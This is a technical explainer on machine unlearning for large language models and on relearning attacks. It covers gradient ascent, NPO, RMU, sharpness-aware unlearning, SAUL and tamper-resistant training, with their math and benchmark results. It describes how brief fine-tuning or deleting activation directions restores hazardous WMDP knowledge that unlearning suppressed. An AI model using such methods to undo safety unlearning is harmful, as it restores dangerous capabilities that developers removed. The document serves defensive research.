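# Sharpness-aware and weight-perturbation unlearning against relearning attacks

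## What is a relearning attack, and why describe it as a change in the weights?

A large language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, several billion numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Some of this is unwelcome, such as private records, copyrighted novels, or laboratory knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Training a new model from scratch without that text would remove it, but few developers can afford to do this for every deletion. Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative that trains the finished model a little further, so that it behaves as if it had never seen a chosen part of its data (the forget set) while still performing well on other data (the retain set).

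In a relearning attack, the attacker briefly fine-tunes an unlearned model (ordinary further training on a small dataset) and recovers much of the removed knowledge. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do this. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that customers of a company that sells fine-tuning as an online service can do it too. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, whereas a jailbreak uses a specially written prompt and leaves them unchanged.

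### The unlearning objective

Most unlearning methods fit one template, which Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta \mid D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta \mid D_r).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when forgetting has succeeded. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets how much retained ability matters relative to forgetting. The gradient of a loss is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, so training lowers the sum by moving the weights a short way in the opposite direction at each step.

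The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. The oldest idea is to run training backwards. Ordinary training minimises the prediction loss, which is the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$. Gradient ascent raises that quantity on the forget set, or equivalently minimises its negative:

$$\ell_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

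Gradient difference adds a term to preserve performance on the data to be retained. Its loss is $\ell_{GD} = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, where both $L$ terms are prediction losses. When $\alpha = 0$, it reduces to gradient ascent.

Gradient ascent has no floor. The logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, so the training keeps pushing long after the model has stopped producing the forbidden text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse: general ability drops to nothing and the model puts out gibberish. Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), borrows from a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO keeps only the rejected half and fills it with forget data. Write $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability of a forget example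 under the current model divided by its probability under the original one. The NPO loss is then

$$\ell_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f} \log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right),$$

with $\beta > 0$ a setting that the developer picks. This loss cannot go below zero.

The gradient takes two steps to derive. First, the derivative of $\log(1 + r^\beta)$ with respect to $\log r$ is $\beta r^\beta / (1 + r^\beta)$. Second, the original model never changes, so the gradient of $\log r$ is simply the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$. Multiplying by $2/\beta$ gives

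$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{NPO} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left( \frac{2 r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right).$$

The last factor is what gradient ascent would use for that example. NPO multiplies it by a weight that starts at 1, when $r = 1$, and falls towards 0 as the example becomes less probable.

How quickly the weight fades depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, which Fan and colleagues used in some of their experiments, an example that has become a hundred times less likely still gets a weight of 0.77. The weight reaches 0.02 only when $r$ is down to about $10^{-20}$. Such a small value is plausible because $y$ can be a whole passage, and its probability is a product over every token (a word or piece of a word). As $\beta$ goes to zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple logistic-regression model, Zhang and colleagues proved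 that the model's weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced, works on a different object. It leaves output probabilities aside and goes for the activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes internally for each token on the way to an answer. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give its forget loss as

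$$\ell_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f} \sum_{t} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2,$$

where $h(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ at a chosen layer, $u$ is a random vector and $c$ a scaling constant. Minimising this drags the activations on hazardous text towards noise. A retain term holds the activations on harmless text where they were. RMU also touches very little of the network: in the set-up of Fan and colleagues it updates layers 5, 6 and 7 out of 32.

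When forgetting has worked, the forget loss is low and the prediction loss on the forget set is high, because a model that has lost a text predicts it badly. For gradient ascent, the forget loss is the negative of the prediction loss. For NPO the relation is looser, but as the probability of a forget example falls, the NPO loss still falls and the prediction loss rises. RMU's loss contains no probabilities, so it is linked to the prediction loss only through the effect of scrambled activations on the output. The attacker tries to lower the prediction loss. A claim that "the loss is flat" around an unlearned model therefore means little unless it specifies which loss.

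### Measuring what a model has forgotten

Most of the numbers come from three benchmarks. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), introduced in the same paper as RMU, tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, including 1,273 on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The evaluator counts the option with the highest probability under the model, out of four, as its answer, so a model can't appear to have unlearned the material just by refusing to respond.

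Fan and colleagues define unlearning effectiveness (UE) as one minus accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Zephyr-7B-beta, the seven-billion-weight model in many of these experiments, answers about 64 percent correctly before any unlearning, for a UE of roughly 0.36. The questions have four options, so random guessing gets a quarter of them right and gives a UE of about 0.75. The useful range of the scale lies between these two values. A much higher score would suggest that the model still encodes the correct answers but picks others.

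*MUSE* (2024) covers copyrighted text from Harry Potter novels and BBC news articles. Its KnowMem score measures whether the model can still answer questions about the content, and its VerbMem score measures whether the model still reproduces the exact wording. Low scores on the forget set are good. Unlearning should also preserve general ability, which is usually tested with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions across 57 tasks from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020).

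Multiple-choice tests have known weaknesses for evaluating unlearning. Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but did not get it to complete sentences on the forgotten topic. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues, using NPO as its example, that MMLU can miss damage that appears when the model has to write free-form answers. WMDP accuracy and MMLU remain the default measures, however. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) starts from both and adds a score for the best of several jailbreaks.

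### How the attack came to light

Four papers in 2024 established the problem, and each later one answered an objection that an earlier one had left open. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined a version of Llama-2 that two other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter universe. They fine-tuned it on 800 and then on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about 1 and 10 percent of the series. The larger set brought the model's familiarity with the stories close to the original model's, but still below it. The obvious objection is that the fine-tuning text contained answers, such as who Harry's friends are, so the model could have learned them from that text even if unlearning had erased them.

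Hu and colleagues raised that objection and designed their experiments to address it. In one, they fine-tuned the unlearned model only on sentences about other characters, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". Before the attack, the model answered "Emily" when asked who campaigns for the house-elves; afterward, it answered "Hermione Granger". The attack recovered names withheld in this way more than 70 percent of the time after light unlearning, and less often after deeper unlearning. They also unlearned WMDP's hazardous material from models, then attacked them with general paragraphs that GPT had written based on public articles. These paragraphs contained no direct answer to any test question. For a model unlearned by gradient ascent, the attack brought the average answer-quality score from a judge model back up from 1.27 to 6.2 on a scale of 1 to 10.

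Their explanation is that unlearning makes each piece of a text improbable without breaking the link between the pieces. To test this, they trained Llama-2 on lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", unlearned the lists, and then retrained on fragments that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, the longest retraining run brought "Mark" back in every test, but when it had occurred only once, no run brought it back.

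Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, fine-tuned unlearned models on data further from the forgotten material. RMU had cut Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP biology from 64.4 to 29.9 percent, and fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set raised it to 61.6. The NPO model recovered less, reaching 52.7 percent, but a thousand retain examples restored accuracy in every model they tried. They call this data unrelated, although their own example of what belongs in a retain set is general biology. Even so, ten passages of harmless text cannot teach a model to answer more than a thousand questions about dangerous pathogens. They also raised the RMU model's accuracy to 64.7 percent without changing any weights, by deleting certain directions from the activations as the model ran, which shows that the knowledge was still there. A July 2026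 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, still rates this the most comprehensive adversarial evaluation of the leading methods.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) provides the cleanest test of whether unlearning removes a fact. Under its strict definition, unlearning has removed an unguessable fact, such as the World Health Organization being founded in 1948 rather than 1949, only if the final weights would look no different had the year been 1949. Nobody can check this directly, so the paper approximates the check with an attack called retraining on T. The evaluator collects facts that do not help in guessing one another and splits them into two sets, T and V. The developer unlearns both. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on T and tests it on V. Because T contains nothing about V, any improvement on V must come from information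 still in the weights.

In their experiments T held 628 facts and V 157, drawn from dates of twentieth-century events, from MMLU and from a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The score is a ratio:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88 percent for all three methods they tried: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They also checked the design with invented birthdays. A model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2 percent on V after training on T, so T reveals little about V. But when they taught the model those birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, gradient difference and the wrong-answer method kept recovery below 35 percent,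 which is a reason to distrust unlearning results on freshly taught facts.

A low score on this test would not prove that the facts were removed, because if a method hid each fact separately, retraining on T might do nothing for V. High scores are much stronger evidence that the facts remained, and they still occur. In the 2026 experiments of Xiao and colleagues, retraining on T raised RMU's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 28.7 to 54.6 percent, compared with 57.6 for the original model.

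Studies of relearning use three kinds of attack data. Some use a few of the actual forget examples. Fan and colleagues use 20, 40 or 60, which restores most or all of the accuracy an NPO model had lost. This is the most natural threat, but it leaves some doubt about how much the attack retaught. Other studies remove that doubt by using facts from the same domain that are disjoint from the exam, as in retraining on T. The third kind is unrelated text, such as news reports or school mathematics. Relearning from such text could also happen by accident, since a customer might undo the unlearning while adapting the model to their own work.

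A method can do well against one kind of relearning attack and badly against another. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* reports that NPO and its relatives generally hold up better against relearning within the unlearned domain, while methods like RMU generally hold up better against fine-tuning outside it.

### The attack as a step in weight space

If ten harmless passages can restore an entire field of knowledge, the passages are not the source of that knowledge. What they supply is a push that moves the weights away from where unlearning left them. That is the case for describing the attack by the push. Fan and colleagues write it as

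$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell_{\text{relearn}}(\theta_u + \delta \mid D_f'),$$

where $\theta_u$ is the unlearned model, $D_f'$ is the attack data and $\delta$ is the total change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. In practice $\ell_{\text{relearn}}$ is usually the prediction loss. Whatever optimiser the attacker runs, and for however many steps, the outcome is $\theta_u + \delta$ for some $\delta$. A defender who cannot foresee the attack data can still ask what happens to the model under *any* small $\delta$, and can train against the worst one. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that takes each gradient at a worst-case nearby point, does roughly this.

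The description also leaves out that real attackers face no limit on the size of $\delta$, and that the retraining data still determines its direction. In the experiment with first names, retraining on English text that ended in "Anthony" succeeded every time, while retraining on gibberish succeeded 9 percent of the time.

"Small" here means small in Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights. If each of seven billion weights changes by 0.00001, the length of $\delta$ is about 0.84.

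The remaining terms are easier to explain for a model with only two weights. Every possible model is a point on a map, and the height of the ground there is the prediction loss on the forget set. This surface is called the loss landscape. The original model lies in a valley because it predicts the forget text well. Unlearning moves it to higher ground, and the attacker tries to bring it back down. The gradient points straight uphill and is longer where the slope is steeper. Fine-tuning lowers the loss by moving the weights in the opposite direction. Real models have billions of weights, so Fan and colleagues draw their landscapes by plotting the loss along two random directions.

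How the slope itself changes from place to place is the business of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a small step,

$$\ell(\theta + \delta) \approx \ell(\theta) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta,$$

with $g$ the gradient and $H$ the Hessian. Suppose the unlearned model stands exactly on a summit, where $g = 0$. If the curvature along the attacker's direction is $-100$, a step of length 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.5. If the curvature is $-1$, the same step lowers it by 0.005. The first summit is sharp and the second is flat. A wide area where the loss is high and the gradient small is a plateau, and an attacker who starts in the middle of one has a long way to go and very little slope to follow.

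The defender minimises the forget loss, which has a different landscape from the prediction loss that the attacker minimises. Under gradient ascent, the forget loss is the negative of the prediction loss, so each maximum of the prediction loss becomes a minimum of the same shape, and the Hessian only changes sign. Under NPO, the shapes also differ, because the gradient includes a weight that shrinks as an example becomes less probable. Once the example is improbable enough, the NPO loss is nearly flat, however steep the prediction loss is at the same point. A flat forgetting minimum, where the forget loss is low and stays low nearby, can therefore occur where the prediction loss has a slope that the attacker can use.

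## How is a worst-case attacker built into unlearning?

The method came from image classifiers and at first had nothing to do with forgetting. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, wanted networks that do better on pictures outside their training data. Two networks can reach the same low training loss, one at the bottom of a narrow crack in the landscape and the other in a broad basin. New pictures produce a slightly different landscape, and if the crack shifts even a little, the network in it ends up on the wall. So SAM minimises the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights, instead of the loss at the weights themselves:

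$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + \delta).$$

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, arrived at nearly the same formula through security research on adversarial training, in which a classifier trains on images altered to fool it. Such classifiers often resist altered versions of their training images much better than altered versions of new ones, and this gap tended to be smaller where the loss was flatter in the weights. Each step of their method therefore alters the images first, then the weights, and takes the gradient with both changes in place.

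They also set the size of each layer's weight change in proportion to the norm of that layer's weights, whereas SAM uses one radius for the whole network. In many networks, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's doesn't change the output. But a fixed radius is then a smaller relative change for the doubled layer and a larger one for the halved layer.

Both papers use the perturbation $\delta$ only to train the classifier. Nobody expected a user to obtain the classifier and change its weights, but an attacker does this to an unlearned language model.

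### The min-max problem

Fan and colleagues connected the two, presenting robust unlearning as an analogue of adversarial training in which the attacker alters weights rather than inputs. Their problem is

$$\min_\theta \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta + \delta \mid D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta \mid D_r) \right].$$

The attacker picks the weight perturbation of norm at most $\rho$ that raises the forget loss most. The defender picks weights that keep the forget loss low even under that perturbation. The retain loss stays outside the inner maximum because the attacker is assumed to have no interest in harming the model's general ability.

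A real relearning attacker minimises a prediction loss on data they choose. The formula assumes that this loss is the negative of the forget loss. It also uses the defender's forget set in place of the attack data, which the defender can't know in advance.

The assumption about the losses holds exactly when the unlearning method is gradient ascent, and partly when it is NPO. On a single forget example, NPO only rescales the gradient from gradient ascent, so the direction that raises the NPO loss fastest also lowers the prediction loss fastest. Over a batch, the fastest directions for the two losses differ because NPO gives a passage less weight as the model forgets it. The simulated attacker therefore concentrates on the passages that the model has forgotten least, while ordinary fine-tuning is usually influenced more by the passages that the model predicts worst.

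RMU fits the assumption least well. Any change that moves the activations off their random target raises its forget loss, even if the model still can't answer hazardous questions. The weight change that raises this loss the most may therefore not help an attacker recover the knowledge.

### Solving for the attacker's move

Finding the exact maximum over billions of weights is out of reach, so SAM replaces the loss near $\theta$ with a straight-line approximation. Write $g = \nabla \ell_f(\theta)$. Then

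$$\ell_f(\theta + \delta) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + g^\top \delta.$$

Only the last term depends on $\delta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g^\top \delta$ is at most $\lVert g \rVert \lVert \delta \rVert$, which is at most $\rho \lVert g \rVert$. The product reaches this bound when $\delta$ points the same way as $g$ and has the full length allowed:

$$\delta^* = \rho\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

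Take a model with two weights, a gradient of $(3, 4)$ and a radius of 0.01. The gradient has length 5, so dividing by its length gives $(0.6, 0.8)$, and $\delta^*$ is $(0.006, 0.008)$. The first-order rise in the forget loss is $3 \times 0.006 + 4 \times 0.008 = 0.05$, which is $\rho$ times the length of the gradient. (The answer depends on how one measures length. If the limit applied to each weight separately, the attacker would move both by the full 0.01, for a rise of 0.07.)

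Because the solution divides by $\lVert g \rVert$, the perturbation always has length $\rho$, so training keeps simulating attacks however flat the forget loss becomes. But the resulting rise in loss is proportional to the gradient's length, so SAM acts much like a penalty on that length. Some other smoothing methods apply such a penalty directly.

### The algorithm, line by line

One training step of SAM-based unlearning runs as follows, with $\eta$ for the learning rate.

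1. Draw a batch of forget examples and a batch of retain examples.
2. Compute the forget gradient $g$ at the current weights $\theta$.
3. Add $\delta^* = \rho\, g / \lVert g \rVert$ to the weights.
4. Compute a second forget gradient, $g'$, at the shifted weights $\theta + \delta^*$. Then take $\delta^*$ off again.
5. Compute the ordinary retain gradient $g_r$ at $\theta$.
6. Update the weights: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(g' + \lambda g_r)$.

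The simulated attack in line 3 is temporary. It is used only to find how the forget loss behaves at the attacked weights, and line 6 uses that information to update the original weights. The update does not include the first gradient, $g$. Each batch gets its own perturbation, so "worst case" means a first-order approximation of the worst case for a few examples at one step of training.

The second gradient adds information about curvature. For a small perturbation, $g' \approx g + H\delta^*$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the forget loss. Suppose that in the two-weight model the curvature is 100 along the first weight and zero along the second. The second gradient is then $(3 + 100 \times 0.006,\; 4) = (3.6, 4)$, whereas plain unlearning would use $(3, 4)$. SAM's step is therefore a fifth larger along the first weight, where a small move by the attacker changes the slope most, and unchanged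 along the second.

Line 4 takes a shortcut. The perturbation depends on the gradient, which depends on the weights, so when $\theta$ moves, $\delta^*$ moves too. The chain rule gives the full gradient of $\ell_f(\theta + \delta^*(\theta))$ as

$$g' + \frac{\rho}{\lVert g \rVert}\, H \left( I - \hat g \hat g^\top \right) g', \qquad \hat g = \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

SAM keeps $g'$ and drops the rest, which contains second derivatives. In the two-weight example, the dropped term is about $(0.077, 0)$ and the kept gradient is $(3.6, 4)$, so dropping the term changes the first component by around two percent. The term would be larger with stronger curvature or a wider radius. Foret and colleagues drop it mainly to save computation, and in one of their early experiments, including it made the results worse.

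Plain unlearning computes two gradients per step, one on forget data and one on retain data. SAM adds a second forget gradient, taken at the perturbed weights, which increases computation by about half if the batches are the same size. The two forget gradients can't be computed in parallel because the first determines the perturbation. An implementation also has to store the perturbation, or a copy of the original weights, while it computes the second gradient. For a method like RMU that trains only a few layers, this storage is much smaller than the model.

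### SAUL: perturb both sides, and stop when enough is forgotten

The min-max problem doesn't specify how much forgetting is enough. The algorithm keeps updating the model as long as the forget loss has a gradient, and each update can damage neighbouring knowledge. The coefficient $\lambda$ controls this only indirectly, and a value that works well for one model or dataset may not suit another.

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, turn the amount of forgetting into a constraint. Let $L_r$ be the prediction loss on the retain set and $L_F$ the prediction loss on the forget set, which is high when forgetting has succeeded. Their starting point is

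$$\min_\theta L_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_F(\theta) \ge \alpha.$$

The developer chooses the threshold $\alpha$. A multiplier, also written $\lambda$ but now adjusted by the algorithm, sets how hard to push. After each batch it changes to

$$\lambda^+ = \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \mu\,(\alpha - L_F)\right),$$

where $\mu$ is a small positive number. Below the threshold the multiplier grows, and above it the multiplier shrinks. When it reaches zero, the algorithm skips the forget update and trains only on the retain set.

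Suppose the threshold is 10, $\mu = 0.001$, and the forget set's prediction loss stays at 2 for five steps. Each step adds 0.008 to the multiplier, which rises from zero to 0.04. If the loss then jumps to 14, each step subtracts 0.004, so forgetting continues for another nine updates before the multiplier reaches zero and forgetting stops. If later training on the retain set lets the loss fall below the threshold again, forgetting resumes.

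SAUL then adds one weight perturbation for the retain loss and one for the forget constraint. The retain perturbation moves the weights a distance $\rho_r$ in the direction that raises the retain loss. The forget perturbation moves them a distance $\rho_f$ in the direction that *lowers* the prediction loss on the forget set, which amounts to a small relearning step. The constraint applies to the loss after that step, so in principle a model satisfies it only if its prediction loss on the forget set stays above $\alpha$ even at the point within $\rho_f$ where that loss is lowest. This formulation expresses the attacker's goal as a lower prediction loss more directly than that of Fan and colleagues. As in SAM, a single gradient step approximates each worst case.

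SAUL's last component keeps two sets of optimiser averages for the same weights, one for forgetting and one for retaining. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares for every weight, and divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. If forget gradients are around 10 and retain gradients around 0.1, shared averages shrink the retain steps to almost nothing. A side effect of separate averages is that AdamW's rescaling cancels most of a slowly changing multiplier on the forget gradients, since multiplying them all by 0.04 reduces their typical size by the same factor. The multiplier in SAUL should therefore mainly turn forgetting on or off rather than adjust its strength.

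The main experiments set the loss threshold at 10. If the loss is an average over tokens, a model at that threshold gives the correct next token a probability of about one in 22,000. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary of the test model, Llama-3.2-1B, would give a loss of about 11.8. A fluent model that had never seen the forget set could still predict which words make plausible answers, so its loss would be far below 10. To reach the threshold, the unlearned model must therefore predict the forget set much worse than a model that was never trained on it.

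Loss is also an unreliable measure of whether the model still gives the answer. A model that assigns the correct token a probability of 0.3 has a loss of 1.2, but it will still output that token if every alternative is less likely. For this reason, Choi and colleagues discuss a constraint based on the margin between the correct token and the most likely alternative, where $\alpha$ is a target rate of forgetting between zero and one. Their main results, however, use the ordinary loss.

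### SAUL's results

The main test was TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The developer fine-tunes a model on facts about these authors, then makes it unlearn 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors. This allows clean measurement, but Deeb and Roger found that unlearning can look more effective on freshly taught facts like these than on knowledge from pretraining.

Choi and colleagues tuned the methods towards nearly complete forgetting and compared how much utility remained. Their utility score is a harmonic mean over three sets of questions: the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts. GPT-5.1 judged the answers. The 1B model scored 81.9 before unlearning. At the 1 percent setting, it scored 72.8 after SAUL and 55.2 after their version of Fan and colleagues' SAM-based method. The next-best method after SAUL that forgot enough was Sharp Min–Max with SAUL's multiplier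 added, which scored 67.1. Sharp Min–Max comes from Tang and Khanna's *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) and deliberately makes the forget loss sharper, the opposite of what SAM does.

On the same model with the 10 percent forget set, SAUL scored 76.9, below Sharp Min–Max both without the multiplier (79.7) and with it (82.0). On the larger Llama-3.2-3B, SAUL scored highest at all three forget set sizes.

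Removing parts of the method gives a better idea of what each one does. The scores below are the same utility measure.

| Variant | 1B model, 1% | 1B model, 10% | 3B model, 1% | 3B model, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAUL | 72.8 | 76.9 | 82.2 | 83.9 |
| Without the multiplier | 57.3 | 68.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Without the forget perturbation | 66.0 | 65.6 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| Without either | 61.2 | 52.3 | 71.4 | 61.7 |

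The paper labels the third row "w/o SAM", but its settings for the 1B model still list a radius for the retain perturbation in that row, so only the forget side seems to lose SAM. Adding the forget perturbation alone raised utility by 8 to 16 points in three of the four columns. In the first column it lowered utility by 4 points, and only the combination with the multiplier did well. Apparently, worst-case perturbation usually helps a model keep its other knowledge during unlearning, a separate benefit from the resistance to relearning that motivated its use.

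The evidence on rephrased questions is weaker. At 10 percent on the 1B model, the full method scored 66.0 and the version without the forget perturbation scored 64.3. Choi and colleagues cite this as a benefit of SAM's extra computation, but the 1.7-point difference is smaller than the standard deviations across five runs, which were 3.8 and 2.8 respectively.

Choi and colleagues tested unlearning on WMDP with Zephyr-7B, following the RMU set-up. All the methods brought accuracy on hazardous questions close to the 25 percent expected from random guessing. SAUL ended at 26.8 percent on biology and 25.1 on cybersecurity, while its MMLU score fell from 58.1 percent to 54.2. BLUR, which nests forgetting and retention as two levels of one optimisation problem, scored 54.0 on MMLU, and the SAM-based method of Fan and colleagues scored only 41.4. That gap is large, but a rival team did the tuning,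 and Choi and colleagues say they cannot credit the gap to the multiplier alone because the methods differ in several ways.

On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, SAUL cut verbatim recall from 99.8 to zero and knowledge of the books from 59.4 to 0.8. That is far below the 28.9 that a Llama-2-7B model trained without the books scored on the same knowledge test, which seems inconsistent with SAUL's stated principle of forgetting "no more than necessary". On the retain set, SAUL scored 48.3, compared with 66.9 for the original model and 74.5 for the one trained without the books. BLUR scored about the same as SAUL (48.4). The method of Fan and colleagues scored 39.0, but its privacy leakage was closest to that of the model trained without the books. According to the paper's appendix, these results come from a single run, although the table gives a spread for each, so small differences are weak evidence.

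The same paper reports how much time and memory the perturbations add. On TOFU with the 3B model, unlearning took 164 seconds with two optimiser states and no perturbation, 221 seconds with SAUL without the forget perturbation, and 267 seconds with full SAUL. If the middle run used the retain perturbation, as the 1B settings suggest, the three runs computed two, three and four gradients per step, and each extra gradient added about 50 seconds. Full SAUL took 63 percent longer than the version without perturbations, and peak memory rose from 79.9 to 84.4 gigabytes.

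None of these experiments includes a relearning attack. Choi and colleagues warn that stability under weight perturbations "does not by itself imply resistance" to adversarial prompts or recovery attacks, and they leave stronger attacks to future work. SAUL's results are evidence about how much general ability a model can keep while it trains against a worst-case attacker, but they don't show that this training stops a real attacker.

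### Rehearsing the whole attack

SAM's attacker takes a single step of fixed length, while real fine-tuning takes many, each from wherever the last one ended. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate the longer process. Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearned hazardous knowledge. Each training step then does the following:

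1. Choose an attack, meaning a dataset and a set of fine-tuning settings.
2. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model with it for $K$ steps.
3. Measure how well the safeguard has survived in the copy, using a tamper-resistance loss that is low when it has.
4. Take the gradient of that loss at the attacked weights and apply it to the *original* weights, together with a retain gradient.

In symbols, with $A(\theta)$ for the weights after attack $A$, TAR solves

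$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_A\left[\ell_{TR}(A(\theta))\right] + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta).$$

The SAM version is the special case of TAR in which the attack is one gradient step of length $\rho$ that raises the forget loss, and the forget loss also serves as $\ell_{TR}$. Both methods treat the gradient at the attacked weights as though it were the gradient at the original ones. This approximation is cruder over many steps. A fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ along a direction with curvature $h$ multiplies any small difference in the starting weights by $1 - \eta h$. If that factor is 0.99, ignoring it for one step is an error of one percent, but over 64 steps the factor compounds to 0.53.

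Simulating a longer attack also takes more compute. With 64 attack steps, the defender must compute 64 gradients before computing the one used to update the model, whereas SAM needs only one before that update. But the simulated attack moves much further from the starting weights than a perturbation of length 0.01, and it follows a path that an attacker might really take.

For the loss in step 3, Tamirisa and colleagues found that maximising the copy's entropy on hazardous text worked better than maximising its prediction loss. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next words. Models trained to maximise prediction loss started an attack with a high loss, but it fell within a few steps. With the entropy objective, the attacker's loss stayed high for much longer.

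Tamirisa and colleagues tested safeguards on biological, chemical and cybersecurity knowledge against a range of fine-tuning attacks, some thousands of steps long. They reported that TAR withstood most of these attacks, where earlier safeguards had failed, but that the model lost some general ability.

The result, as stated, did not hold up in an independent test. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and another defence, varying details of the attack that should hardly matter, such as the random seed, the fine-tuning code and the training settings. With these modest changes, some attacks recovered much of what the safeguard had suppressed. They concluded that such evaluations can easily make a defence look more durable than it is, and urged developers to limit their claims to attacks they have tested thoroughly.

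A defence trained against simulated attacks has this problem because its designers must choose which attacks to simulate, and a real attacker can use a learning rate they didn't include. SAM avoids that choice because its perturbation depends only on the forget set, the forget loss and the radius, not on the attacker's optimiser or number of steps. However, it provides something like a guarantee only within a very small neighbourhood of the model's weights, and an attacker can leave that neighbourhood with a few ordinary fine-tuning steps.

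## What do random weight noise and other smoothing methods do differently?

SAM tests the model against a single weight perturbation at each step, the worst one according to a linear approximation of the loss. Fan and colleagues tried four other ways to keep the forget loss from changing quickly around a point: adding random noise to the weights, penalizing the gradient, penalizing the curvature, and averaging the weights over training. Each responds to a different feature of the loss landscape, so a model can count as "flat" under one method but not another.

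### Four ways to smooth the forget loss

Randomised smoothing replaces the forget loss with its average under Gaussian noise in the weights:

$$\ell_f^{RS}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 I)}\; \ell_f(\theta + \delta).$$

Each weight gets its own random shift, typically of size $\sigma$. Nobody can compute the exact average over all possible shifts, so Fan and colleagues draw three noise vectors per step and average the forget gradients at the three shifted points.

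A short calculation shows what this penalises. Take the second-order approximation of the forget loss, $\ell_f + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2} \delta^\top H \delta$. The shifts are positive as often as negative, so the slope term averages to zero. In the curvature term, the product of two different weights' shifts also averages to zero, while the square of each shift averages to $\sigma^2$. What remains is

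$$\ell_f^{RS}(\theta) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\, \mathrm{tr}(H).$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, is the sum of the curvatures along all the weights. SAM instead adds about $\rho \lVert g \rVert$, which depends on the slope.

In the earlier two-weight model, the gradient is $(3, 4)$ and the curvature is 100 along the first weight and zero along the second. SAM with a radius of 0.01 adds 0.05 to the loss. Noise with the same typical length ($\sigma$ of about 0.007) adds 0.0025, and would add the same amount if the gradient were zero. Random noise therefore doesn't penalize a steady slope, even though one is enough for an attacker. The trace can also be zero despite curvature, because curvatures of 100 in one direction and $-100$ in another cancel.

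The gradient penalty targets the slope directly:

$$\ell_f^{GP}(\theta) = \ell_f(\theta) + \gamma \lVert \nabla \ell_f(\theta) \rVert,$$

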